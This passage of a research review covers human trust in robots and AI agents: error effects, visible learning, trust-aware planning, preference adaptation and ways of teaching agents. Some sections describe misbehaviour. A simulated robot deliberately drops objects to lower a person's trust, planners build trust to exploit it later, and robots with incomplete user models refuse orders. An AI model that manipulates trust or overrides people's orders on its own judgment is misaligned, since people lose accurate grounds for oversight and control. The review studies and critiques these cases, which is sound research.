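The kind of task seems to matter a good deal. Wald, Puthuveetil and Erickson (2024), in *Do Mistakes Matter?*, tested two robots that assist people physically. One wiped shaving cream off a person's lower leg with a wet washcloth, to simulate bathing someone in bed, and the other fed people with a spoon. Each task had three sets of three trials. The first set went smoothly, and the researchers spread three programmed errors at random across the other two. Hardly any participants suspected that the errors were deliberate.

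Ten younger adults (median age 26) tried both robots. Their ratings of the bathing robot's reliability and competence fell after the second set but almost returned to the starting level after the third, even though the errors continued. Their ratings of the feeding robot fell and stayed down.

The feeding result roughly fits the Beta model. Six successes and three failures would leave the example person's trust at 0.50, down from 0.71 after the first set. The bathing result doesn't fit, because when errors continue at the same rate, the model moves trust steadily towards its long-run level and can't produce a fall followed by a recovery. Wald and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest that people may have seen the bathing errors as less severe. Stopping too early leaves some foam on the leg, whereas the worst feeding error flung food at the participant. In the worst bathing error,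 though, the arm pressed down on the person's leg until the experimenters stopped it. Perhaps the first bathing errors startled people, who then regained trust in the robot when they found that the errors had little effect.

Nine older adults, with a median age of 83, tried only the feeding robot, and their ratings didn't change significantly at any point. The difference between the age groups wasn't significant either, so we can't conclude that older people are more forgiving. When asked whether the robot had done what they expected, only four of the nine mentioned errors, compared with eight of nine younger adults. Some of the older participants may have kept their trust because they hadn't noticed anything wrong. They also judged the robot more on other grounds, such as whether it would replace human company.

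Errors also did little harm to trust in a factory-style task. In *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker*, Sarkar, Araiza-Illan and Eder (2017) had people build a toy racing car with a robot that sometimes failed to pick up a part or gave wrong instructions. Whether the robot was faulty had no significant effect on how trustworthy or even how competent people found it. An earlier experiment with a home-care robot, the model for this study, had found a clear loss of trust. In the construction tasks mentioned earlier, two errors were enough to make people less willing to give a robot more work. Together, these results make it doubtful that a single $v_f$ could describe a person across different tasks.

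### Watching the agent improve

None of these robots learned from their mistakes. People seem to judge an error differently when they can see that the system learns from it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term algorithm aversion for people's tendency to choose a worse human forecaster over a better algorithm after seeing the algorithm make mistakes. One explanation is that people expect humans to learn from experience and algorithms to repeat their errors. In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that consumers tend to assume this, and that pointing out an algorithm's ability to learn makes them more willing to take its advice.

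In *Watch Me Improve*, Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of visible learning in an online experiment. The 452 participants could earn a bonus in a forecasting task, with advice from an imperfect human or algorithm. Some had seen the adviser's earlier performance and others hadn't, and the adviser either improved over time or didn't. People who hadn't seen their adviser perform relied on the algorithm about as much as on the human. Seeing an algorithm make errors reduced people's reliance on it, but this effect disappeared when they could see that the algorithm was learning. In a later series of experiments with 905 participants, *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI*, Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues (2025) found that the preference for humans over AI shrank significantly when both were improving, in tattoo design as well as in law, logistics and sales.

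This is encouraging for agents that learn what their users want, but Berger and colleagues measured reliance rather than trust, and their task had a correct answer that was the same for everyone. An assistant learning one person's taste has no such shared answer, so it has no public record of improvement. There is also a risk of overtrust. If people rely on a system more just because they are told it can learn, a company can gain that reliance for a product that learns slowly or learns the wrong thing. It would help to know how much of the effect comes from seeing the learning and how much from the better performance that follows. Moorman, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay (2022), in *Towards Cognitive Robots That People Accept in Their Home*, proposed an experiment to separate the two. Some participants would watch a robot learn to prepare a plate of food and medicine, others would watch it download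 the skill, and everyone would then see the same final performance.

People who teach the agent themselves may be even more tolerant of its mistakes. Chi and Malle (2024), in *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, tested whether interactive teaching changes trust and found that it can restore and build trust even when the robot learns imperfectly. Trust also affects how people teach. In earlier work, *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, Chi and Malle (2023) found that people choose between telling a robot what to do and evaluating what it did, depending on its recent performance, its overall progress and their growing trust in it. This supports part of the feedback loop suggested at the start, in which a person's trust influences what the agent gets to learn from, but it doesn't show whether low trust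 makes the agent learn less.

### Robots that estimate trust and plan around it

If a program can predict trust, a robot can use the prediction to decide what to do next. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2019), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built such a robot using a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model for choosing a series of actions when part of the situation is hidden. In their trust-POMDP, the hidden part is how much the person trusts the robot, on a scale from 1 to 7. The robot estimates this from the person's actions and its own successes and failures. Both sides know the goal, unlike in an assistance game, where the person's goal is hidden.

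The task was to clear three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass off a table. Whenever the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or step in and move the object themselves, which scored 0. The other scores depended on the object:

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Letting it try pays off if success is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | possible at all |
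| Can | 2 | −4 | more than 67% likely |
| Glass | 3 | −9 | more than 75% likely |

The last column follows from the scores. The expected score for moving the glass, $3p - 9(1-p)$, is above zero only when $p$ is above 0.75. Chen and colleagues assume that people are noisily rational and that their estimate of $p$ rises with trust. Someone who thinks the robot has a 60% chance of success will let it move the glass only about 14% of the time, but at 90% they will let it do so about 86% of the time. With a bottle, the same change in confidence only raises the figure from 65% to 71%. So a robot that people don't yet trust should start with the bottles, where they have little reason to stop it, and leave the glass until its successes have raised their trust.

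The researchers fitted the model to data from 222 people online, then tested the robot with other participants. The comparison robot did not account for trust and started with the most valuable object, the glass. Neither robot ever failed. In the online experiment, 201 participants watched videos and intervened 31% less often for the glass and 54% less often for the can when the robot accounted for trust in its planning. With a real arm and 20 participants, interventions fell by 71% for the glass and to zero for the can. Team scores were significantly higher with the robot that accounted for trust in both experiments.

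It is unclear how much estimating trust contributed, because the experiments didn't include a robot that always took the bottles first without modelling anyone, which might have done just as well. The model of human choices that included trust fitted the data only slightly better than one without it, despite having more parameters. Participants' reported trust rose by similar amounts with both robots, so the trust-aware robot did better by relying on that trust at a better moment, rather than by building more of it.

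### Managing trust or deserving it

In a simulation with no human participants, Chen and colleagues then tested a robot that had a 90% chance of breaking the glass and could also fail on purpose. It began with the can to see how the simulated person would respond. If the person stepped in, this suggested that their trust was already low, and the robot soon moved on to the glass. If the person let it continue, it deliberately dropped bottles to lower their trust, so that they would stop it when it reached for the glass.

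A robot that fails on purpose is an uncomfortable partner, even when it does so to save a glass. Once a robot's planner accounts for trust, the robot can change that trust by performing better or by choosing what the person sees. In the same simulations, a robot that tried to maximise trust reached for the glass first, when the person was most likely to step in. This kept the glass safe but also kept the person from learning how poorly the robot handled glasses.

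Rewarding an agent for trust can also distort its advice. The drone in the study by Bhat and colleagues earned a bonus whenever its recommendation turned out well enough to raise trust. Suppose one house in five contains a threat, and an injury is ten times as bad as the delay from sending the vehicle. Going straight in turns out better four times in five, but on average it is twice as bad as sending the vehicle. A large enough bonus would still lead the drone to recommend going straight in, because that advice usually looks right. The bonus therefore restores the agent's incentive to impress the person, which the assistance game had removed.

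Other planners build trust so that they can use it later. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023), which uses the Beta model in further threat-search experiments, describes one by Zahedi and colleagues for cases where the person may misunderstand the environment. While trust is low, the robot does what the person expects, even if it is less efficient. Once trust is high enough, the robot switches to the better plan, which would have looked wrong to the person before. The person may well benefit, but a swindler uses the same sequence when repaying several small loans before asking for a large one.

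Chen and colleagues reply that their robot aims at calibrated trust. Its reward is the team's score, with nothing added for being trusted, so it raises trust that is too low for its abilities and lowers trust that is too high. In the simulations it scored −1.33 on average, compared with −1.67 for the robot that maximised trust. The difference is small, but it shows that maximising trust can conflict with maximising the team's score. Chen and colleagues also doubt that warnings are enough, since drivers who have gone thousands of miles without trouble may ignore advice to keep their hands on the wheel.

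## Whether adopting the user's priorities earns trust

In the table-clearing task, the person and the robot agreed on what counted as success. People often share a goal but disagree about priorities. Two soldiers may both want to search a town quickly and come back unhurt, but only one of them will take a risk to save five minutes. An agent that learns a person's priorities could adopt them as its own. Researchers who study preference learning tend to assume that this benefits the team. Bhat and Shi tested whether it does and whether it earns trust.

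### Health or time

Their threat-search task is a later version of the drone task, with 40 sites in each mission. The drone now only reports the chance of a threat at each site, and a separate advice system, called the robot here, recommends whether to send the armoured vehicle in first. The vehicle takes about 15 seconds to deploy, and a participant who meets a threat without it loses 5 points of health. The researchers asked participants to finish quickly and protect the soldier's health, but let them decide how much each mattered.

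A person's priorities come down to a single number, the health weight $w$, between 0 and 1:

$$\text{cost} = w \times \text{health cost} + (1-w) \times \text{time cost}$$

The robot also has a health weight, which may differ from the person's. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) simulated the task with a penalty of 10 for an injury and 10 for deploying the vehicle, before weighting. With these penalties, the vehicle is worth sending when the chance of a threat is above $(1-w)/w$, where $w$ is the health weight. For a weight of 0.7, the threshold is about 43%. A robot with equal weights of 0.5 would give reckless advice, because it would never recommend sending the vehicle, as even a certain injury carries no greater penalty than the delay.

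### How much a yes reveals

The robot starts with a probability for each possible health weight and updates it by Bayes' rule after every choice, much as in the drill example. The complication is that people may accept advice because they would have done the same anyway or because they trust the robot. Bhat and Shi assume that a person whose trust is $t$ simply follows the advice with probability $t$, and otherwise makes their own, noisily rational choice. If $q$ is the chance that they would choose the recommended action unaided, then

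$$P(\text{accept}) = t + (1-t)\,q, \qquad P(\text{refuse}) = (1-t)(1-q).$$

The robot estimates $t$ with the Beta model from the previous section, using the trust rating that the person gives after each site.

Suppose the robot recommends the vehicle for a site with a 50% chance of a threat, and considers only two kinds of people. Without a recommendation, a cautious person would send the vehicle 80% of the time ($q = 0.8$) and a hasty person 20% of the time ($q = 0.2$). With the simulation's costs, these probabilities correspond to health weights of about 0.76 and 0.57.

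| | High trust ($t = 0.9$) | Low trust ($t = 0.2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious person accepts | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Hasty person accepts | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| An acceptance favours "cautious" by | 1.07 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
| Cautious person refuses | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Hasty person refuses | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| A refusal favours "hasty" by | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |

A refusal is equally informative at any level of trust below 1, because the factor $1-t$ appears in both probabilities and cancels out. But an acceptance from a trusting person provides almost no information. At $t = 0.9$, it takes about 22 acceptances to outweigh one refusal. Refusals are also rare when trust is high. Over 40 sites like this one, the cautious person would refuse about once and the hasty person about three times, compared with about 6 and 26 times at low trust.

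So the agent learns little about a trusting user's priorities when that user follows its advice. Someone who approves nearly everything an assistant suggests may do so because they trust it, not because it has their priorities right. An agent that ignored trust would treat each acceptance as 4-to-1 evidence for "cautious" and soon become sure of a priority the person might not have. However, the formula treats trust as a willingness to follow any advice, whereas a real person might trust the robot about empty-looking houses and overrule it about dangerous ones.

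*Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) also reports that, with this formula, the robot's reward does not need a bonus for gaining trust, provided the robot's weights match the person's. In an earlier model from the same group, the robot could manipulate a person's trust unless its reward included that bonus, which can itself distort the robot's advice.

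### Two experiments with different results

Bhat and Shi compared three robots. The non-learner assumed the person's weights were the same as its own. The non-adaptive learner estimated the person's weights and used them to predict trust and choices, but still based its advice on its own fixed weights. The adaptive learner adopted the person's estimated weights. Every participant completed one mission with each robot, in varying order.

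In the first experiment, with 30 students, the learning started from an informed prior, which was based on earlier participants' average weights and leaned towards saving health. In the second, with 24 students, it started from a uniform prior, which treats every weight as equally likely.

| | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Informed prior (30 students)** | | | |
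| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Advice followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Intention to rely on it (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| **Uniform prior (24 students)** | | | |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Advice followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on it (1 to 7) | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
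| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

With the uniform prior, people trusted the adaptive robot far more than the non-learner or the non-adaptive learner. The difference was even larger at the end of the mission, when trust was 0.64 for the adaptive robot and 0.33 for the non-learner. Participants also reported a lower workload and less frustration with the adaptive robot. The non-adaptive learner did little better than the non-learner, so learning a person's priorities added little trust unless the robot's advice reflected them.

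Team performance, scored as the health and time left at the end and weighted by the priorities each participant had stated beforehand, didn't improve significantly in either experiment. The University of Michigan's *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives* (2024), a press release on the study, claims that both trust and team performance improve when the robot adapts, but the tests don't support the claim about performance. Participants did believe they had performed better with the adaptive robot. Bhat and colleagues suggest that in the second experiment the screen already gave people enough information to decide for themselves, so they acted in much the same way whatever the robot advised. The adaptive robot mostly learned to recommend what they were going to do anyway, which is of limited use, though it may have made the job less tiring. The extra trust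 could therefore be a response to being agreed with.

With the informed prior, none of the measures of trust differed between the robots. The only significant difference was that people intended to rely less on the adaptive robot than on the non-learner. Bhat and Shi think the adaptive robot's small adjustments may have made it seem unpredictable. That is plausible, but one significant result among seven measures could also be chance.

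### The robot's own weights

According to the study's abstract, the results differed because the priors did, and alignment helps when the robot lacks a good starting estimate of the person's values. But the prior can't explain why trust in the non-learner was 0.73 in the first experiment and 0.42 in the second, since a different starting point for learning shouldn't affect a robot that doesn't learn. The two experiments had different participants, but both groups were students at the same university with an average age of 21 or 22.

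The robot's own fixed weights probably differed too. Bhat and Shi don't state them, but in an early report on 12 students doing the same task, Bhat and colleagues mention that the uniform prior also set the weights of the two robots that didn't adapt. The simulation gave its non-adaptive robot a health weight of 0.5, the mean of a uniform prior. Bhat and Shi suggest that adaptation made no difference in the first experiment because the robot's priorities already closely matched the participants'.

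If this is right, the first experiment compared adaptation with a good default and the second with a bad one. A default of 0.5 would have made the robot much less inclined to send the vehicle than participants who cared more about health, in a town where 23 of the 40 sites contained a threat. The experiments would show that an adviser with bad priorities loses trust and that learning the user's priorities can restore most of it. They wouldn't show that people value personal adaptation for its own sake, since a sensible default did just as well. A good default was fairly easy to find for students with similar priorities. As Bhat and Shi point out, it would be harder for a more varied group, where learning each person's weights should be more useful.

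### When a mismatch matters

Bhat and colleagues paired simulated people and robots with different health weights and compared towns where 30% or 70% of sites contained a threat. Pairing a cautious person with a risk-taking robot, or the reverse, could make trust very low by the end of the mission, but mainly in the more dangerous town. In the safer town, even a robot with the wrong priorities kept most of the person's trust. An adaptive robot kept people's trust whatever their weights. The robot with a health weight fixed at 0.5 lost the trust of people who cared more about health, and lost more of it as threats became more common.

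Matching priorities didn't always help, however. Trust was generally low when the person and the robot were both extremely cautious. The simulated people judged each recommendation by its outcome, as the earlier drone study did. Where only 30% of sites contain a threat, even a sensible precaution looks like a needless delay seven times out of ten, so the simulated people came to see a robot with exactly their own priorities as too cautious.

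This follows from an assumption built into the simulated people. Real participants could see the drone's threat estimate again when they rated their trust, so some of them may have given the robot credit for a sensible precaution. Bhat and colleagues also present their experiment with 24 students as support for the simulation, but these are the same 24 people as in the second experiment above, and they searched only a dangerous town. The researchers did not test the claim about safer towns with real people.

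The closest thing to an independent check is an experiment in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), in which a robot assumed, rightly or wrongly, that its human partner was risk-averse or risk-seeking. When the assumption was wrong, teams earned less reward and completed fewer tasks, people rated the robot as less trustworthy, and their trust declined over time. This supports the finding on trust, but here a mismatch also harmed performance. One possible reason is that a robot that acts can do more damage with the wrong priorities than one that only gives advice. In simulated trials, the robot's actions also surprised its partner more when its assumption was wrong, so some of the lost trust may come from unpredictability rather than from the priorities.

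No exact replication of the Bhat experiments seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Bhat's *Publications* page lists a 2025 follow-up in which the weights depend on the situation. This is more realistic, since someone running out of time may accept more risk. The weights came from an online study, but the robots were compared only in simulation. More generally, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of value alignment research, describes just two studies in which people explored or used a system to assess how well it was aligned.

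### Obeying orders or following preferences

Adopting a person's priorities is different from doing whatever they ask. A self-driving car should let its owner take over if it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) give this example in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, where they work out when a robot should follow an order and when it should follow its own estimate of what the person wants.

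Their model resembles an assistance game, except that the person gives the robot an order at each step. The robot learns from these orders and chooses whether to obey. The autonomy advantage is the average extra reward it earns compared with obeying:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\text{robot's action}) - R(\text{ordered action})\right]$$

A robot that always obeys has $\Delta = 0$. In a simplified game where each decision is independent of the last, a robot that chooses the best action given everything it has learned never has a negative $\Delta$, because obeying is always one of its options. It does strictly better than an obedient robot unless the person is perfectly rational, but to do so it must sometimes disobey. If a person orders the better of two options 80% of the time, an obedient robot delivers the better option 80% of the time. A robot that has fully learned the person's preferences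 delivers it every time, but has to refuse one order in five. The more often people give bad orders, the more a learning robot can eventually gain, but it also learns more slowly because their orders are less reliable evidence of what they want.

The argument depends on the robot having an accurate model of what people care about. A travel assistant, for example, might know about price and journey time but not about fear of flying. If its user asked for a train ticket when a flight was cheaper and faster, the assistant would treat the request as a mistake and book the flight. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose model left out things that mattered to the person disobeyed too often and could end up doing worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots whose model included irrelevant factors were more obedient than they needed to be, but they still did better than robots that always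 obeyed. So it is safer to include too many considerations in the model than too few.

Milli and colleagues also propose a way for the robot to detect that its model of the user's preferences is missing something. Their robot uses a maximum likelihood estimate, picking the preferences that best explain the orders so far, without any prior. After a single order, such a robot should agree with the order if some preferences it can represent would make that order the best choice. The robot therefore obeys for a trial period and checks how often the preferences it infers from a single order would lead it to the action ordered. If they often lead to a different action, the model is probably incomplete and the robot goes on obeying. In simulation, with a trial period of ten orders, this improved results when the model was incomplete, and the robot did as well as before when the model was complete.

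Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders but should lean towards obedience for now. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) take a similar position in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*. They consider a machine that always obeys not very useful and possibly unsafe, but they add that machines will sometimes be wrong to refuse, and that people shouldn't accept those refusals. Neither group tested how people react to being refused. Milli and colleagues' model includes no penalty for the refusal itself, but a real owner whose robot ignores one order in five might switch it off before discovering that it was right.

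### Persuading without insisting

*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), by Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues, tested a robot that weighed the value of a better outcome against a penalty for disagreeing with the user. Participants used a joystick to steer a robot arm towards one of two bottles. The robot estimated which bottle the person wanted and how likely they were to switch to its choice once they saw where it was heading. It earned 11 points for the better bottle and 10 for the other, and lost up to 0.32 points for every step on which it visibly disagreed with the person. About three steps of disagreement could cancel nearly all of the 1-point gain from the better bottle. The robot therefore began by moving towards the better bottle, continued if the person seemed willing to follow, and gave way if they insisted on the other.

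The team divided 51 people among three robots. One always went for the better bottle, one always followed the person's preference, and one adapted as described. With the adaptive robot, 9 of 16 people steered towards the better bottle in the last of three rounds, and 12 did so at least once. With the robot that always followed the person's preference, 15 of 17 kept to their first choice throughout. People gave the adaptive robot an average trust rating of 3.94 out of 5, significantly higher than the robot that always went for the better bottle. Trust in the adaptive robot did not differ significantly from trust in the robot that always followed the person's preference.

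This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The "better" bottle was the one the participant hadn't chosen, and nothing was wrong with their own choice. People had no strong reason to prefer either bottle, so it was easy to give way. They also couldn't tell whether the robot had steered them well, so their trust can't have depended on the quality of its guidance. The groups were also so small that the study could have missed a moderate loss of trust compared with the fully compliant robot. The comparison with the stubborn robot is weaker still because the researchers don't report telling that group, as they told the other two, that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. Some people in that group may have thought it was broken.

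A more demanding test would give people a real preference and let them find out later whether the robot had been right. The driving study in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) at least makes the interaction more realistic. Each participant drives alongside a merging car, completing 20 merges with each of three versions of its controller that balance influence and trust differently. They then rate their trust, their comfort and how well they could anticipate the car.

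### Do people want a car that drives like them?

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the way people drive is a guide to how they want a self-driving car to drive. Participants tended to prefer a significantly more defensive style than their own. They preferred the style they thought was theirs, but they actually drove more aggressively than that. Many designers had assumed that aggressive drivers would want aggressive cars and defensive drivers would want defensive ones.

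This is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning. A car that inferred from its owner's driving how they weighed speed against safety, and then adopted those weights, would drive more aggressively than the owner wanted, even if its estimate were perfect. A driver may take a narrow gap because they feel in control, yet dislike it when the car does the same. The threat-search task mostly avoids this problem because the robot learns from the same kind of decision it later advises on, and the person still makes the final choice.

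Other driving research is mixed. In *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation on drivers’ lane changing*, drivers preferred the more automated of two systems even though it changed lanes quite differently from them, apparently because they liked not having to intervene. By contrast, *Holistic Vehicle Instrumentation for Assessing Driver Driving Styles* cites studies in which people preferred a car that drove much as they did. It also describes an experiment by Yusof and colleagues in which assertive and defensive drivers tried three simulated styles of automated driving. Drivers preferred the defensive style overall, though preferences varied with their own style. Natarajan and colleagues, whose work Bhat and colleagues summarise, found that people trusted a car more when it kept adapting to their changing preferences.

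These findings are compatible if people want a car to suit them without copying how they drive. A car could start with a style somewhat more defensive than its owner's and adjust based on how the owner reacts as a passenger. Asking people what style they want might also work better than watching them drive, since participants in Basu and colleagues' study had a better idea of their preferred style than of how they actually drove.

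## Teaching the agent and seeing what it has learned

The driving studies suggest that an agent can watch someone closely and still draw the wrong conclusion about what they want. Most alternatives require more from the user. A driver can grab the wheel, choose between two recorded drives, press a button or answer a question. These methods differ in how much the agent learns and how much work the user has to do.

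### What each way of teaching costs

| What the user does | What the agent can conclude | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates the task, for example by guiding a robot's arm | What to do in the situations shown, and which reward function would explain it | A full performance, often several |
| Corrects the agent partway through | The correction is better than what the agent was about to do | Constant watching, plus the effort of each correction |
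| Chooses between two options | The chosen option scores higher | Studying both options, over many rounds |
| Says yes or no to an action | The action was or wasn't acceptable | Very little each time, but many answers |
| Answers a question | Whatever the answer contains, including reasons and exceptions | Reading, thinking and being interrupted |
| Does their own part of the task | Their actions probably fit their preferences | Nothing extra |

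*A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) explains that choices between options are popular because people find it hard to score behaviour consistently on a scale from 0 to 1. But each choice reveals little. Suppose a household robot is considering 16 equally likely ways a family might want its table laid. The best two-way question splits them eight and eight, so the robot needs four answers to find the right one. An answer that halves the possibilities gives one bit of information, and an agent that picks its own two-way questions can't average more than that per answer, because it doesn't know the answers in advance.

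A family member does know, and can choose a pair of examples that rules out 12 of the 16, which provides two bits of information. Two such pairs would leave only one of the 16. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, simulated teachers who choose the pairs themselves. When these teachers knew exactly what the learner already believed, they needed about half as many rounds as a learner choosing its own questions.

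A yes-or-no rating is quicker still. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes such ratings as fast and low-effort, but adds that a robot needs more of them. A "no" is often less informative than a "yes". If a robot passes one of four ingredients and only one of the four is right, a "no" still leaves three candidates, whereas a "yes" identifies the right one.

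A correction is more informative because it also shows what the agent should have done. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) describes a method designed to learn still more from each correction. When a person steps in, the agent predicts the situations its own course would have led to over the next few moments and treats the person's action as the better choice in those situations too. The person should then have to step in less often, but the method assumes that they always know the best action and demonstrate it accurately. The experiments were also only in simulation.

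Questions can bring out details that users wouldn't think to mention. The system in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) asks people visual questions about the picture they want, instead of relying on them to describe it all in a prompt. The questions brought the pictures closer to what users wanted, and none of six workload ratings differed significantly from those for ordinary prompting. Answering the questions may still have taken effort, but that effort may have replaced the work of rewording prompts. Users of ordinary prompting complained of trying one wording after another and getting something quite different from what they wanted.

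Language models can also ask for clarification before they answer. *Less Back-and-Forth* (2026), which compares prompting strategies, measures effort by the number of turns before the user accepts an answer and by the amount of text, but not by time. A count of turns would not capture the effort of answering a question that takes five minutes to think about.

Effort is only one of the things that matter to users. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) had people rate four ways of stating preferences on mental effort, how fully they could express themselves, and whether they trusted the result to be optimal. A yes/no button takes little effort, but it doesn't let users say that something is fine on weekdays and not on Sundays.

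### Ordinary actions as lessons

*Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, HRI 2026) presents a way for a robot to learn a person's preferences while they work together. A robot arm passes ingredients to a person, who assembles a pizza. Both know which toppings the pizza needs, but only the person knows how they like to work, for example with cheese before sauce, or with no more than two ingredients on the table at once. The person can press buttons to mark the robot's behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable. The robot also learns from the person's actions. If they add cheese when they could have added sauce, it counts adding cheese as accepted and everything else they could have done at that moment as rejected.

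The robot then looks for the preferences that best explain these choices, using the noisily rational model from the drill example:

$$P(a_H \mid s, w) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,[R_{\text{goal}}(s, a_H) + c\; w \cdot \phi(s, a_H)]\big)$$

Here $\phi$ lists features of the action, such as whether the cheese went on before the sauce. The robot is trying to learn the weights $w$, and $c$ sets how much preferences count compared with finishing the pizza. The robot assumes that the same $w$ governs both the person's actions and what they want from the robot, so someone who puts cheese on first presumably wants the robot to pass it first. This assumption is reasonable in a kitchen, but it would fail for drivers who want their car to drive more defensively than they do.

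The team tested the method with 100 simulated people, who made ten pizzas each, and with 21 real people, who made three each after a practice pizza. The error below is the distance between the learned and true weights, so lower is better. The last column shows how often a robot using the learned weights would have chosen something other than the best action.

| Evidence used | Error, simulated people | Error, real people | Wrong actions, real people |
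|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons only | 0.25 | 1.01 | 47% |
| Ordinary actions only | 0.24 | 0.91 | 33% |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.85 | 36% |

In simulation, the combination was clearly best. With real people, the type of evidence had no significant effect on the error (p = 0.07), and ordinary actions alone led to slightly fewer wrong actions than the combination. The simulated people pressed the correct button at every step, which real people don't do.

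Candon and colleagues hope that people will spend less time teaching robots, but they didn't measure teaching time. They also ran the learning afterwards on recorded data, so the participants never worked with a robot that had adapted to them, and the study can't show whether they would have trusted such a robot more.

An earlier experiment did let people feel the difference. In *Simultaneously learning intentions and preferences during physical human-robot cooperation*, van der Spaa, Kober and Gienger (2024) had 24 people work with a robot arm to move a clothes hanger between three supports. The robot had to infer their destination from their movements. After each of nine moves, it also updated its model of the order in which they liked to shift, lower and turn the hanger. A comparison robot copied what the person had done the last time they started from the same support. The nine moves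 took four minutes at most.

Participants found the task easier with the learning robot, felt that it understood their preferences better, and trusted it more. However, their ratings of mental demand, physical demand and effort didn't differ significantly between the robots, and the learning robot didn't reduce the force they had to use. Many found its straight-line movements unnatural. The evidence on trust is modest because it comes from one of twelve questions, with p = 0.03 in a one-tailed test. The copying robot often moved toward the wrong support without hesitating, while the learning robot tended to wait when it was uncertain. Participants may have trusted the learning robot as much for waiting as for learning their preferences.

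### Ways to show what the agent has learned

If an agent learns from ordinary actions, its user may not know what it has learned. Habibian and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which the less an agent involves its teacher, the fewer chances the teacher has to see what it has learned and what it is still uncertain about. A question can reveal both. If a robot shows two ways of carrying a chair leg that begin with the same grip and end in different places, the teacher can infer that it has learned the grip but not the destination. An agent that asks no questions has to show its progress some other way.

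A robot can show its goal through its movement. Predictable motion is what an observer would expect if they already knew the goal, usually a short and efficient path. Legible motion helps an observer who doesn't know the goal to work it out early, often by exaggerating the direction of travel. For example, an arm reaching for the left of two cups might swing further left than it needs to. Legible motion requires no screen, but it reveals only the current goal, and it doesn't always help. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found no significant effect of legibility on how accurately people judged whether a robot needed correcting. But they had ten people in each condition, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

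A display can show the agent's current guess directly. This is especially useful in shared autonomy, where the arm's movement is a mixture of the person's command $u_h$ and the robot's own action $u_r$:

$$u = (1-\alpha)\,u_h + \alpha\,u_r$$

The value of $\alpha$ rises with the robot's confidence. If $\alpha$ is 0.7 and the robot has guessed the wrong object, the person has to steer against an arm that is mostly following the robot's plan, perhaps without knowing why. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of telling people what the robot had inferred, with 25 participants and the same inference throughout. One drew a box around the object the robot thought the person wanted. Another drew boxes around every candidate, with confidence scores and colours from red to green. The other two were spoken, one giving the top guess and the other giving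 the likelier candidates with percentages.

With feedback, the robot's guess matched the person's intention more often, and people made fewer corrections. Showing the robot's full belief rather than its top guess didn't consistently improve agreement or trust. People's preferences depended on the task. When they were shelving groceries, 52% liked the full visual display best and 24% the single box. In a more cluttered recycling task, 16% liked the full display best and 48% the single box. Hardly anyone chose the spoken percentages.

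Boxes and colours work for objects on a table but not for a rule such as "keep emails to clients short". For language-model assistants, the natural display is a plain-language summary that the user can edit. The desktop assistant described at the start already keeps its lessons as short written rules, so it has something suitable to show. *Promptile* (2026) takes a similar approach with a browser extension that finds reusable statements of preference in a person's past prompts. Users can inspect, edit and reorder these before inserting them into a new prompt. The accompanying study compares this with ChatGPT's built-in memory and examines whether it saves effort and makes the reuse of preferences easier to understand and control. An editable summary also offers a cheap form of teaching, since deleting one wrong rule may replace dozens of corrections. (How people react to reading inferences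 about themselves is a separate matter, covered later.)

Another option is to show what the agent would do in situations where the choice matters. For example, watching an assistant correctly file a hundred newsletters tells a user little about how it would answer an angry client. Habibian and colleagues describe a self-driving car that selects videos of its driving to show how aggressively it drives. People may need help to learn from such examples. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) borrowed two classroom methods, having learners explain things to themselves and giving them examples that contain mistakes. It found trends towards better memory of how the robot behaves.

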